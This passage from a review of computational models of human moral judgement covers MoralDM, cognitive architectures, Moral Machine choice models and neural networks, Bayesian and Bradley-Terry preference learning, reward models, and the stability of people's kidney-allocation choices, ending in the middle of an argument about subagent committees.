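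These scores are less impressive than they look. In all eight dilemmas of the first test, participants had favoured the option with the smaller total benefit, so a one-line program that always picked the smaller total would also have scored eight out of eight. *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* (Blass and Forbus, 2015), which continued the project, points out a similar problem in its collection of dilemmas, where the right answer was always "do nothing" except in eight trolley-like cases. If the collection includes the twelve dilemmas from the second test, as seems likely, a program that never acted would have got one more of them right than MoralDM did.

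The scores of the separate modules are more informative because they bear on whether the program needed several parts. In the first test, the rules alone got all eight right and analogy alone got five. In the second, the rules got 8 of 12 and analogy got 11, the same as the full program. So one module did as well as the combination in each test, but it was a different module each time. One of the dilemmas the rules failed on was about Israeli settlements. The program had no rule stating that some Israelis treat land as a protected value, but it found an analogy with a dilemma about a nature preserve and gave the majority's answer.

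Dehghani and colleagues worried about "tailorability", the risk that a researcher describes a case in whatever way makes the program succeed. The parsing software reduces this risk, since other projects used it too. But it couldn't translate eight of the twelve dilemmas in the second test, so the researchers encoded those by hand. It would also be hard for anyone else to rebuild the program from the 2008 papers, which contradict each other. In *An Integrated Reasoning Approach*, MoralDM becomes more sensitive to numbers when an action causes harm indirectly, while in the other two papers it becomes less sensitive.

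### Learning from solved cases

Blass and Forbus tested the analogy module on a harder set, the eight trolley-like cases, which come in four matched pairs. In one pair, a bomb in a restaurant threatens nine guests. People generally accept throwing the bomb onto the patio, where it will kill one guest, but don't accept throwing a guest onto the bomb. Because the two stories in a pair share most of their details but have opposite answers, a program that looks for the most similar story can easily pick the wrong one. A program that never acts gets four of the eight right.

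Their solution was to merge similar solved cases into a generalisation. The program records how often each fact occurs in the merged cases and ignores rare facts. When it merges a bomb story with a trolley story, it ignores the bomb and the trolley and keeps the causal structure that the stories share. This version answered each of the eight cases correctly after learning from the other seven. It did as well as a version that compared each new case in detail with every stored case, which would be impractical for a memory as large as a person's. Looking for analogies among individual cases was less accurate once the program had five or more cases to learn from.

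The program had a lot of help, though. Blass and Forbus gave it the right choice for each solved case, with a justification. Before it drew any analogies, hand-written rules determined whether the action used the harm as a means, which is the difference between the two bomb stories. The researchers also added some common sense by hand, such as that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers die. The program discarded any answer that contradicted a known fact, so in this set-up it could fail to answer but never answer wrongly.

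Blass and Forbus say that their system followed the principle of double effect without being given it explicitly. This is true in a narrow sense. The program learned which verdict goes with harm as a means and which with harm as a side effect, but it didn't learn to tell the two apart, which in Mikhail's theory is a large part of what the mind has to do. The result suggests that a program that already represents the right features can learn a moral rule from very few examples, though Blass and Forbus call their results preliminary.

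### Three models of the whole mind

Ron Sun's cognitive architecture, CLARION, has four subsystems. One selects actions, one stores general knowledge, one handles drives and goals, and one monitors and adjusts the others. Each has an implicit level, whose workings a person couldn't put into words, and an explicit level of rules and facts.

*Two Models of Moral Judgment* (Bretz and Sun, 2018) uses CLARION to compare two theories. One model follows dual-process theory. In the other, a person's motives influence both implicit and explicit processes, and there is no strict division between emotion and reason. Both models rated how permissible it was to act in versions of the trolley problem, and Bretz and Sun compared the ratings and simulated reaction times with human data. *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025), a review of nine implemented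 systems, reports that the motivational model reproduced all the main features of the human data, while the dual-process model reproduced part of the pattern. The dual-process model failed on impersonal dilemmas, in which the agent does not harm anyone up close.

This was a better test than MoralDM's because it used graded ratings instead of a single choice and compared two theories within the same framework. But Bretz and Sun chose how to program the rival theory, which lost, and a defender of dual-process theory might have programmed it differently. New dilemmas that neither model was designed around would give a fairer comparison.

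LIDA, developed by the computer scientist Stan Franklin and his group, divides thought into rapid cycles. In each cycle, the system interprets what it perceives, the interpretations compete for attention, the winning one becomes available to the rest of the system, and the system selects an action. Wendell Wallach, Franklin and Colin Allen proposed in 2010 that LIDA could also make moral decisions. Feelings attached to what the system perceives would settle easy cases in a single cycle. In harder cases, proposals and objections would come to attention over many cycles until one proposal met no further objection. They presented this only as a design and didn't test it against human verdicts.

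A later LIDA program did run, but it was much simpler. Tamas Madl and Franklin simulated a carer that hears another call, possibly urgent, while feeding a patient and has to decide whether to finish the feeding. Hajdas writes that Madl and Franklin limited the carer's behaviour with a few constraints because full ethical theories were too complex to implement, and that they reported no evaluation beyond running the simulation.

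The psychologist Philip Barnard's Interacting Cognitive Subsystems divides the mind into the most parts. *The Role of Cognitive Architectures in the Modelling of Human Virtue* (Watts, 2024) lists nine subsystems. Three take in sights, sounds and bodily sensations, two control the limbs and speech, and two support verbal and visual imagery. The last two, which are central, are a "propositional" subsystem for concepts and an "implicational" one for intuitive, emotional and bodily meaning. No subsystem controls the others, and each uses its own code, so information has to be translated when it passes between them.

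Watts uses the two central subsystems to explain why people who sincerely value helping others may still walk past someone in trouble. A person can commit to a value conceptually before the intuitive subsystem has absorbed it, and people in a hurry rely on intuition. This explains why behaviour departs from judgement, but it does not predict the judgements themselves. Researchers have implemented only parts of the architecture, and Watts describes his moral application as a very preliminary sketch.

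### Does human-like judgement need human-like mechanisms?

The AI researchers Paul Bello and Selmer Bringsjord argued for this whole approach in 2013. Moral judgements depend on concepts such as intention, responsibility and personhood. Philosophers haven't agreed on definitions of these concepts that a programmer could write down, yet ordinary people use them every day, in ways that depend partly on how the human mind works. Bello and Bringsjord concluded that a machine that judges as people do, and explains itself in terms they understand, should have similar mechanisms. An important one is mindreading, the ability to work out what others believe, want and intend.

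The case of Grace and the white powder supports part of this argument. MoralDM's published rules cover protected values, quantities, causes and the difference between acting and doing nothing, but not beliefs. With these rules, the program cannot distinguish a Grace who knowingly poisons someone from one who mistakes the poison for sugar.

But a flexible enough network could learn from examples how beliefs affect verdicts, without a separate mindreading component. Bello and Bringsjord's argument is stronger where people misread each other's minds in characteristic ways, because a program with the same mechanism should make the same mistakes even in unfamiliar cases. Researchers could test this by removing the mindreading component from a simulation and checking whether its predictions get worse only where beliefs matter.

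Bello's later work shows that much remains to be done. He and Will Bridewell programmed self-control, which they consider a foundation for moral agency, in an architecture called ARCADIA. The agent carries a green key back to base and has to resist picking up a yellow one, an act the program classes as immoral. Hajdas notes that Bello and Bridewell hard-coded the conflict between the two actions and did not describe a formal validation procedure.

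### What researchers have built so far

Hajdas found that the nine systems all used different architectures and shared no benchmark. Only three aimed to model human moral judgement, and their tasks differed too much for them to be ranked. These were the CLARION models, a simulated society whose members choose to hit, yield to, greet or ignore each other, and a simulated brain that learns not to eat apples belonging to someone else. The review is a bachelor's thesis, and it gives only a partial picture because it excludes systems that use neural networks and doesn't cover MoralDM. Still, its conclusion that these architectures currently support only small-scale experiments also fits MoralDM's record.

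Some of the systems work with ordinary language, including a storytelling robot that talks with users about their beliefs. For example, it stops insisting on a face mask when a user mentions an allergy. But it chooses from replies written in advance. Its 64 test participants rated how ethical, persuasive and engaging it was, which doesn't measure whether it can predict their moral judgements.

In *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI*, Yaacov (2025) proposes a system that would generate and weigh arguments from several ethical perspectives in natural language. He criticises MoralDM and similar programs for applying only one perspective to each decision. He aims to make good decisions, but his criticism also matters for predicting human ones. MoralDM switches between two modes and returns a single choice, whereas people's support for cutting in line rose gradually from one queue story to the next.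 A program that weighed several considerations together could represent such gradual changes. Yaacov's system is so far a conceptual framework, with no results to compare with people's judgements.

This work used few cases partly because they were laborious to prepare. In 2008, Dehghani and colleagues considered unrestricted language understanding beyond the state of the art, so they used simplified English and had an experimenter choose between readings. Language models can now do much of this preparation, and some researchers use them to supply the inputs to an explicit moral theory.

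## Simple choice models against neural networks on the Moral Machine data

Tests of MoralDM used at most sixteen dilemmas at a time. The Moral Machine, a website launched in 2016 by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, collected people's choices in millions of different dilemmas. With that much data, researchers can train a neural network and a small explicit model on the same choices, see which predicts better, and work out what the better one has learned.

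### The Moral Machine experiment

Each visitor to the Moral Machine website saw drawings of a self-driving car whose brakes had failed. The car could stay on course and kill one group or swerve and kill another, and the visitor clicked the outcome they preferred. Each group had one to five members, chosen from twenty characters that included a man, a girl, a pregnant woman, a male executive, a criminal, a dog and a cat. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

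The dilemmas came in sessions of thirteen. One was completely random, and the other twelve covered six contrasts, with two dilemmas each: humans or pets, more lives or fewer, young or old, women or men, fit or unfit, and high or low social status. The site also randomised which group the car would hit if it did nothing, whether one of the groups was inside the car, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This let the researchers estimate the effect of each factor separately. The strongest preferences were for saving humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones, averaged over the other factors.

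Preferences varied by region. For example, the preference for the young was much weaker in a cluster of countries that included Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The visitors chose to take part, so they don't represent their countries. Like the boxcar study, the site collected choices between two options, not a verdict on each.

### Three choice models and a network

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* uses 15,226,477 of these decisions, all from dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Mayank Agrawal, Joshua Peterson and Thomas Griffiths took their explicit models from the economics of choice. In these models, people give each side a value and tend to save the side with the higher one.

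In the utilitarian model, the value of a side is the sum of its members' utilities:

v = Σ uᵢlᵢ,

where lᵢ is the number of characters of type i on that side and uᵢ is the utility of one of them. The name is a loose one, because the model can give a doctor a higher utility than a homeless person.

In the deontological model, the value depends on principles:

v = Σ λₘfₘ,

where fₘ is 1 if principle m applies to that side and 0 if it doesn't, and λₘ is the strength of the principle. There are two principles. A side loses value if the car would have to swerve to save it, and it loses value if its members are crossing illegally. The hybrid model adds the two sums together:

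v = Σ uᵢlᵢ + Σ λₘfₘ.

All three models turn values into probabilities with the softmax rule:

P(save left) = e^v(left) / (e^v(left) + e^v(right)).

Equal values give 50%, and the probability depends only on the difference between the two values.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an adult is worth 0.7 and a girl 1.2, that having to swerve costs 0.3, and that crossing illegally costs 1.0. The car is heading for a man and a woman who are crossing illegally, and it could swerve into a girl who is crossing legally. Saving the adults incurs both penalties, so the models predict:

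- utilitarian: 1.4 for the adults and 1.2 for the girl, so 55% of people save the adults;
- deontological: −1.3 for the adults and 0 for the girl, so 21% save the adults;
- hybrid: 1.4 − 1.3 = 0.1 for the adults and 1.2 for the girl, so 25% save the adults.

The hybrid model had 22 parameters, the twenty utilities and the two penalties, while the neural network had over 3,000. The network's 42 inputs contained the same information the hybrid model used: twenty numbers for the characters on the left, twenty for those on the right, one for the car's position and one for the crossing signal. But in the network, any input could change the effect of any other, so a girl could have a different value on each side of the road.

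### How much data the network needed

The choice models predicted well from small samples, and more data hardly improved them. The neural network predicted badly from small samples but overtook the choice models as the data grew. In an earlier conference paper, which used a slightly different set of 12,478,340 decisions, Agrawal and colleagues found that the network was ahead once it was trained on more than about 100,000 decisions. A laboratory experiment with a few hundred participants would have favoured the choice models and given little evidence that they were missing anything.

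On the larger set, the hybrid model correctly predicted 75.6% of decisions and the network 76.8%, in dilemmas that neither had been trained on. The 1.2-point difference is small, but with millions of decisions it is unlikely to be chance. It suggests that people's choices follow some patterns that the hybrid model can't express.

Standard statistics doesn't help much in finding those patterns. The Akaike information criterion, a common score for comparing models, includes a penalty for each parameter. Over 15 million decisions, the penalty for 3,000 extra parameters is about 0.0004 per decision, while the network's score was better by 0.053. The criterion therefore ranks the network higher, but it doesn't show what the network has learned.

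### Scientific regret minimization

A natural way to improve a model is to look at its biggest mistakes. In a very large dataset, though, many of the biggest mistakes are faults in the data. Let f(x) be the true share of people who would save the left side in dilemma x, y the recorded answer, and g(x) the model's prediction. If the noise in the record has variance σ², the average squared error is

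E[(y − g)²] = E[(f − g)²] + σ².

Only the first term on the right measures what is wrong with the model. As the number of dilemmas grows, the largest errors are more likely to come from extreme noise.

Agrawal and colleagues therefore compared the choice model with the network's predictions instead of with the recorded answers. They call this scientific regret minimization, because it concentrates on errors that a better model could have avoided. The network makes mistakes too, but it learns from many similar dilemmas, so one strange result has little effect on it. With enough data, its mistakes should distort the comparison less than the noise in the recorded answers does. The researchers assumed they had enough data once the network began to predict people's answers better than the choice model did.

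The largest gap between the choice model and the data was for a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, with a dog and three cats on the other side. According to the records, over 99% of 649 people let the car kill the four humans. The choice model predicted about 12% and the network about 17%. Agrawal and colleagues found 44 similar dilemmas, and in each, only 11% to 26% of people chose to kill the humans.

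The 649 answers, which appear to show that people prefer cats to executives, are almost certainly wrong. Sampling error can't be the reason, because the standard error for 649 people would be about 1.5 percentage points if the true share were 17%. A recording fault or a burst of answers from one source seems more likely.

The method misses mistakes that the network and the choice model share, because it only examines cases where their predictions differ.

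### The added principles

The choice model and the network differed most on dilemmas in which a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. In one example from the conference paper, 78% of people saved a pregnant woman over a cat. The network predicted 80%, but the choice model predicted 41%.

With the invented numbers from earlier, a man in this position is worth 0.7 − 1.3 = −0.6. If a cat is worth 0.1, the hybrid model predicts that only 33% of people will save the man. Increasing the man's utility would worsen the predictions for dilemmas between humans, so the researchers instead added a principle that applies only when all the characters on one side are human and all those on the other are animals. If this principle is worth 1.5 to the human side, the man's value rises to 0.9 and the prediction to 69%.

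Another group of errors suggested a similar principle favouring the young over the old. Both principles were among the six contrasts that the Moral Machine's designers had built into the dilemmas, so Agrawal and colleagues added all six to the choice model. In later rounds they split the contrasts more finely, for example by separating doctors from other adults, and let them interact with the crossing signal and the car's position.

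| Model | Accuracy, 2019 conference paper | Accuracy, later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 73.2% | 71.9% |
| Hybrid | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Hybrid with six added principles | 77.1% | 76.0% |
| Final choice model | – | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 77.4% | 76.8% |

With six more parameters, the choice model came within 0.3 points of the network in the conference paper and within 0.8 points in the later one. This is good evidence that a short explicit model can nearly match a network once somebody knows the right features. Closing the rest of the gap took many more parameters. The final model's published list has 211 weights, and they are harder to interpret than their labels suggest. For example, a dog's utility is 0.333 and a man's is 0.339, but a separate weight for humans against animals accounts for most of the difference in how the model values them.

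An automatic search for features produced a less accurate model than adding six principles to the hybrid model. Agrawal and colleagues started with all the hybrid model's features and every combination of two or three of them, then used a statistical procedure to repeatedly discard those with no clear effect. The resulting model had 181 features and an accuracy of 75.8%. Whether a dilemma sets humans against animals depends on all the characters present, so no combination of three features can represent it.

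The network seems to have learned the six contrasts from the data. Adding them as extra inputs improved its predictions on small samples but not on large ones. This supports the idea that a flexible learner with enough examples can form useful features that nobody designed. The evidence is indirect, though, because the researchers relied on the network's accuracy and didn't look inside it.

Language models may be able to take over the human part of the method. In *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) used Centaur, a model that predicts human behaviour in psychology experiments, to find gaps in an explicit model. A language model then proposed revisions. The resulting models reached the noise ceiling, but on a task about weighing several attributes of an option, not on moral dilemmas.

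### Three effects in new experiments

Patterns found by searching a large dataset may be accidents of that dataset. Agrawal and colleagues therefore chose three patterns, wrote down their predictions in advance and tested them on about 2,000 new participants.

The first was that people partly exclude criminals from the preference for humans over animals. When the car was heading for a person crossing legally, 88% of participants saved a homeless man over a dog, but only 65% saved a criminal. Criminals did significantly worse in all eighteen comparisons with other people.

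The second was about children who cross illegally. In the Moral Machine data, people were more forgiving of a child alone than of a child with an adult, as if they held only the adult responsible. The experiment found a significant difference in three of the four cases where the researchers had predicted one, but the direction is unclear. The published table shows participants saving the young side *more* often when an adult was present, for example 71% against 64%. Either the column labels are swapped or the experiment found the opposite effect, so this result needs checking.

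The third was about crossings with no signal, where nobody can tell who is breaking the law. People apparently give the benefit of the doubt there to those they already prefer to save. When a woman was in the car's path, participants saved her about as often as the average of the legal and illegal cases (55% against 50%, not a significant difference). They saved a man only 14% of the time, well below his average of 25%. The same happened with athletes and large people, and all eight of the researchers' predictions were correct.

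### Values for individuals and groups

These choice models give everyone in the world the same utilities, so they can't predict disagreement between two people who face the same dilemma. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Richard Kim and colleagues estimated values for each person. They described every outcome with 18 features, such as young, female, doctor, human and crossing illegally. Each person has a weight for each feature, and the probability of choosing to swerve is

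P(swerve) = 1 / (1 + e^−U),

where U is the value of the outcome if the car swerves minus the value if it stays. This is the softmax rule in another form.

Kim and colleagues had eight answers from each person to learn from, which is too few to estimate 18 weights. Their model makes up for this by assuming that a person's weights come from a normal distribution for the group:

wᵢ ~ Normal(w^g, Σ^g).

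Here wᵢ is the person's set of weights, w^g is the group's average, and Σ^g describes how much members differ and which weights tend to go together. A model that has levels like this and updates its estimates as evidence comes in is called a hierarchical Bayesian model. It starts its estimate of a person's weights at the group's average and adjusts it to fit that person's answers. If people who care more about infants also tend to care more about pregnant women, a person's choice about an infant changes its estimates of both weights.

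A version without the group level couldn't use one person's answers to predict another's, so unlike the full model, it didn't improve as the researchers added people. The full model also predicted how long people took to answer. In 22,451 decisions, US visitors answered more slowly when the model's predicted probability of swerving was close to 50%.

In *Modeling of moral decisions with deep learning*, Wiedeman, Wang and Kruger (2020) compared this kind of Bayesian model with a neural network on simulated people, whose answers they generated with Kim's formula. The network did better when the simulated values were far from a normal distribution, which the Bayesian model still assumed. But training the network further on eight answers from one person did not significantly improve its predictions for that person. The Bayesian model's assumption about groups lets it learn from very few answers,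 but makes it less accurate when the assumption is false.

It is harder to say whether this assumption is false for real people. Sivill (2019), in *Ethical and Statistical Considerations in Models of Moral Judgments*, questions it because it implies that few people hold values far from their group's average. She also doubts that everyone playing an online game takes the questions seriously. Her adapted model predicted 82% of choices in a virtual-reality driving experiment, but that task had only six kinds of character, so the figure isn't comparable with those from the Moral Machine.

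### Supplied features and forced choices

These models received a complete list of what could affect the outcome, namely the characters, the signal and the car's position, so they didn't have to extract those facts from a story. The diabetic customer in the deli is harder to model because someone first has to notice that needing sugar is different from wanting lunch. The Moral Machine's designers had also built the dilemmas around the six contrasts that later improved the choice model. Matching people's judgements on these data shows that a network can combine relevant facts, but not that it can find them in a description. Researchers have since given language models the same dilemmas as text.

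The two-option format can also create preferences that people would reject. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, asked Americans and Britons how companies should program self-driving cars. When participants had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When other participants were also given the option of treating men and women equally, 97.9% chose it. A model fitted to the forced choices would learn to favour women and then fail to predict the second group's answers.

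The Moral Machine team replied that the third option sounded better because it left out the word "kill". They pointed out that when Bigman and Gray changed the wording, support for equality fell by at least 16 points on half of the questions. The team also had data from 585,531 visitors who used sliders to show how much each factor should count, where the midpoint meant equal treatment. These visitors still clearly favoured the young. On social status they most often chose equality, although their earlier choices had favoured people of high status. So the format matters a good deal for status and gender, and the evidence on age is mixed.

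Real drivers also have other options and don't know who will die. Awad and colleagues acknowledge that it is unrealistic to be completely certain who the characters are and what will happen to them. In a survey cited in *Trolleys, crashes, and perception*, people preferred the car to stay in its lane and brake, whether or not this led to the best outcome, but the Moral Machine didn't offer that choice.

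### Does the hybrid model show two processes?

The hybrid model predicted better than either of its halves, but this isn't evidence for Greene's or Cushman's theory that two processes produce moral judgements. The model adds all its terms into one number for each side, and the fitting procedure treats utilities and principles the same way. The researchers decided which terms to call utilitarian and which deontological, and relabelling them would not change any prediction. Kim's model doesn't divide its terms this way. It lists swerving and illegal crossing as features alongside "young" and "doctor", with one weight each.

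In Kim's model, people take longer to decide when the two outcomes have similar values, so the response times don't require two processes either. Greene's theory instead explains hard dilemmas as a conflict between emotion and calculation. Two processes could still produce these data, since their outputs might combine into something very close to a weighted sum.

To find out whether the penalty for swerving and the characters' utilities have different sources, researchers would have to interfere with one process and see which weights change. If time pressure increased the penalty but left the utilities alone, that would be some evidence that the sources differ. *Human decision-making biases in the moral dilemmas of autonomous vehicles* describes seven studies modelled on the Moral Machine that vary how people make the decision and whose perspective they take. Experiments like these can provide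 evidence that the Moral Machine's forty million choices can't, because those choices were all made under the same conditions.

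## Learning a person's moral preferences from choices

The Moral Machine models turned choices into weights for features such as "young" or "crossing illegally". Researchers use the same approach for many other decisions, including who should get a kidney and which of two chatbot answers is better. They start with preference data, records of which option people chose from two or more, and fit a model to them to infer what people value. Such a model may predict new choices badly, or predict them well and still be wrong about what the person values.

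### From comparisons to scores

Most of these models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for ranking things that people compare in pairs. It gives each option a score s, and

P(A chosen over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s(A) − s(B))).

This is the softmax rule for two options, so again only the difference between the scores matters. A difference of 1 gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, a difference of 2 gives 88%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The scores can't show whether both options are acceptable or both are wrong.

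To fit the model, a computer starts with arbitrary scores and adjusts them to make the recorded choices more probable. Each recorded choice adds a penalty of −ln P(chosen option), which is 0.31 if the chosen option scores 1 higher than the other and 1.31 if it scores 1 lower.

Researchers usually calculate an option's score from its features, which lets the model score options that nobody has compared yet. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, did this for choices between two kidney patients. A patient's score was a weighted sum of the number of dependents, the decades of life the transplant would add, alcoholic drinks per day and past crimes, with separate weights for each participant. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone's weights are 0.8 per dependent and 0.5 per extra decade. Patient A has two dependents and would gain one decade,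 while patient B has no dependents and would gain two. A scores 2.1 and B scores 1.0, so the model predicts that this person will choose A 75% of the time.

### Reward models

Developers of language models use the same formula on a much larger scale. They show people two answers to the same prompt and ask which is better. A neural network, called a reward model, takes the prompt and one answer and scores the answer. Training uses the same penalty as before to adjust the network's weights so that the chosen answers score higher than the rejected ones. The developers then train the language model further to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

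The kidney model has four weights, each with a stated meaning. A reward model can have billions of weights with no assigned meaning, which lets it score any text but makes it hard to tell what the score measures. People comparing answers usually care about accuracy, tone and usefulness as well as any moral issue, so a high score doesn't mean that anyone judged the answer morally good.

### What pooling loses

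A reward model usually learns from many people's comparisons without knowing who made which. Suppose half of them choose answer A over answer B 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time. The pooled figure is 50%, so both answers get the same score, just as they would if nobody had a preference. If the first group makes up 70% of the people instead, the pooled figure is 66% and A scores about 0.66 higher than B. A system that always picks the higher score will then choose A every time, even though 30% of the people usually prefer B.

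Sometimes no set of scores fits the pooled choices. Suppose three people rank three patients. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two of the three people prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three patients the same score and predicts a 50-50 split on every pair, although the actual split is 67-33 each time. Each person's ranking is consistent, so the problem comes only from pooling them.

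Pooling people's choices has the advantage of averaging out passing moods, but Boerstler and colleagues warn that it can dilute minority opinions and that a narrow majority may be unreliable. In one of their kidney cases, participants chose patient A 52.9% of the time, while on average participants departed from their own usual answer about 14% of the time.

A model can also match the majority's choice without reproducing how much people disagree. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025) reports that language models mostly chose the patient most people favoured, but gave nearly the same answer every time, whereas people's answers were split between the two patients.

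### The same questions ten times

A personal model avoids pooling, but it assumes that a person has fairly stable preferences to learn. Boerstler and colleagues tested this by asking people some of the same questions in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 pairs of patients, six of which appeared in every session with the patients' positions and the order of the features shuffled. The researchers analysed 19 of the 30 people recruited for the first study and 52 of the 82 recruited for the second, excluding those who gave fewer than 300 answers.

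Three of the repeated pairs in each study had an obvious winner, and people chose that patient about 99% of the time. The other three were meant to be difficult. In one of these difficult pairs, from the second study, patient A would gain 10 years of life, had one elderly dependent and had waited five years. Patient B would gain 20 years, had no dependents and had waited three years. The patients also differed in weight and in how many hours they could work afterwards.

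The researchers measured stability as the share of a person's answers that went to the patient they chose more often. For the difficult pairs in the second study, it averaged between 86% and 88%, well above the 59% or so that someone would score on average by tossing a coin all 20 times. Coin tosses would score above the minimum of 50% because one side usually comes up more often by chance. Still, only 5 of the 52 participants gave the same answer every time to all six pairs.

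Participants don't seem to have changed their answers out of carelessness. For the pair described above, they took 13.7 seconds on average when they went against their usual choice and 9.1 seconds when they didn't. Choices were less stable when a participant's own weights gave the two patients similar scores, as the Bradley-Terry formula predicts (the correlation between stability and the gap in scores was 0.43). However, this isn't a fully independent test of the formula, because the weights came partly from the same answers.

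This instability lowers the noise ceiling, the highest accuracy a model can be expected to reach. If someone chooses the same patient in a pair 86% of the time, the ceiling for that pair is 86%. Easy pairs are uninformative because nearly everyone answers them the same way. To learn how someone weighs years of life against dependents, a researcher has to ask about close cases, where the answers are least reliable.

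Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and compared the models' predictions over every possible pair of patients. Models from different sessions of the same person agreed about 80% of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 74% for models of different people. This comparison probably understates how consistent people are, because each session model was fitted to only about 60 answers and was therefore less reliable than the models of different people, which used all of each person's sessions. When the researchers simulated a person who followed one fixed rule, the session models still agreed only about 88% of the time, so more than half of the gap between 80% and perfect agreement could come from the small samples.

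### How people explain their choices

In a weighted sum, a patient's first dependent adds as much as the second. Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, interviewed 20 people in the United States about which patient should get a kidney, and found that ten used thresholds or other non-linear rules. Some cared whether a patient had any dependents but not how many. Others ignored most of the features to make the decision easier, or gave each patient a point for every feature in their favour and compared the totals.

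Four people changed an opinion during the interview, and six were unsure of their judgements. Some said that more information about a patient might change their decision. This suggests that people's answers may also be unstable because they are still working out what they think. A model fitted to their early answers would then reflect a view they no longer hold.

The reasons people give for their choices may be justifications they came up with afterwards, so the interviews are more useful for choosing which rules to test than for showing which rules people use.

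### Models that edit and combine features

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn such rules from choices. It works in two steps. It first "edits" each feature by passing it through a function h learned for that feature. It then adds up the edited values and compares the totals:

P(A chosen over B) = σ(Σ hᵢ(aᵢ) − Σ hᵢ(bᵢ)),

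where aᵢ and bᵢ are the patients' values on feature i, and σ turns a difference into a probability, as in the Bradley-Terry formula. If each h just multiplies the feature by a fixed weight, this is the ordinary weighted sum.

Suppose someone cares only whether a patient has any dependents. The model can learn h(0) = 0 and h(1) = h(2) = 1. If the patients are otherwise equal, it predicts that this person will choose a patient with one dependent over a patient with none 73% of the time, and will choose equally often between a patient with one dependent and a patient with two. A weighted sum has to predict the same percentage for both comparisons. One feature can also change how the model edits another, so that extra years of life matter only for patients without dependents.

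Cousins and colleagues derive this form from a few assumptions about choice. They assume that the order in which the patients appear makes no difference, and that the probability of choosing A over C follows from the probabilities for A over B and B over C. For example, if someone has a 73% chance of choosing A over B and the same chance of choosing B over C, the Bradley-Terry formula gives an 88% chance of choosing A over C. They also limit how features interact. The researchers acknowledge that people sometimes violate such assumptions, so the model may describe how someone would like to decide rather than how they do.

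They tested the model on 15 participants from the first kidney study and 40 from the second, and on five simulated people who followed rules like those from the interviews. They fitted a model to 70% of each person's answers, tested it on the rest, and compared the results with ten other kinds of model, including these:

| Model | First study | Second study | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step model | 90% | 90% | 89% |
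| Logistic regression | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Random forest | 86% | 85% | 87% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Bradley-Terry | 90% | 78% | 77% |

Logistic regression turns a weighted sum into a probability. On real people, the two-step model beat it by at most one percentage point, while accuracy varied by about five points from person to person. So there is little evidence that the two-step model predicts better. It did better on the simulated people, but Cousins and colleagues had programmed several of them to use the kinds of threshold it can represent. Bradley-Terry with weighted features has almost the same form as logistic regression, so its low score in the second study presumably reflects how the researchers set it up.

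The two-step model may explain choices better than logistic regression. In the model's account of one participant in the first study, any number of dependents counted about equally, past crimes hardly mattered, and extra years of life counted only when the patient had no dependents. Logistic regression also gave past crimes little weight but did not capture the other two patterns. Its accuracy was nearly as high, at 76% compared with 78% for the two-step model. The two-step model recovered the thresholds that the researchers had programmed into one simulated person, but nobody knows the real participant's true rule. A good next step would be to compare the learned rules with what participants say about their reasoning, then test both on new pairs for which they predict different choices.

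### One choice, several motives

Even a consistent choice may not show why someone made it. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025), in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, studied this with a dictator game, in which one player chooses between two ways of paying both players. Suppose the total is fixed at $6 and the chooser prefers $3 each to $5 for themselves and $1 for the other person. They may be generous or dislike inequality. The choice can't show which, because with a fixed total, giving the other person more always narrows the gap until the shares are equal. If the total can vary, the chooser can also compare $3 each with $3 for themselves and $5 for the other person. A generous person gives the other person $5, while someone who dislikes inequality chooses $3 each.

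Stanley and colleagues varied each payment between 1 and 5, which gives 625 possible games, and compared 526 formulas for how people might value the results. The best formula put about nine times as much weight on the chooser's own payment as on a stranger's. Under this formula, choosers also disliked being ahead more than being behind, although other participants who predicted their choices expected the opposite. The result depends on the formula having the right terms. Without a term for generosity, for example, generous choices look like dislike of inequality.

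Better-designed comparisons can separate motives like these, but only if the researcher first assumes a rule for how motives lead to choices. Stanley and colleagues assumed the softmax rule. Two further arguments give reason to doubt that a single set of values lies behind the choices, and that choices could reveal it.

### A person as a committee

In Greene's and Cushman's theories, different processes can favour different answers to the same moral question. If each process has its own aim, the person's choices may not maximise any single quantity. Suppose one process favours finishing some work and another favours resting. Each blocks the other, and the person spends the evening scrolling through a phone, which serves neither aim. A model that infers values from choices would assign value to scrolling. The wording of a question could also give one process more influence than another, and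 the model would then learn different values from differently worded surveys.

In *Why Subagents?*, John Wentworth makes the argument more precisely, using an example about pizza. Someone prefers pepperoni or mushroom to plain cheese, and prefers both toppings together to either one alone. But if they have one of the two toppings, they won't swap it for the other. They aren't indifferent, because an indifferent person would swap for a small bonus. They also aren't irrational in the usual sense, because no series of swaps they would accept leaves them worse off.

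No single utility function over toppings describes these preferences. If pepperoni had the higher utility, the person would give up mushroom for it. If the two were equal, they would accept the small bonus. A committee of two describes them easily. One member wants pepperoni, the other wants mushrooms, and either can veto a change:

| Pizza | First member's utility | Second member's utility |
|---|---|---|
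| Plain cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Pepperoni | 1 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 0 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

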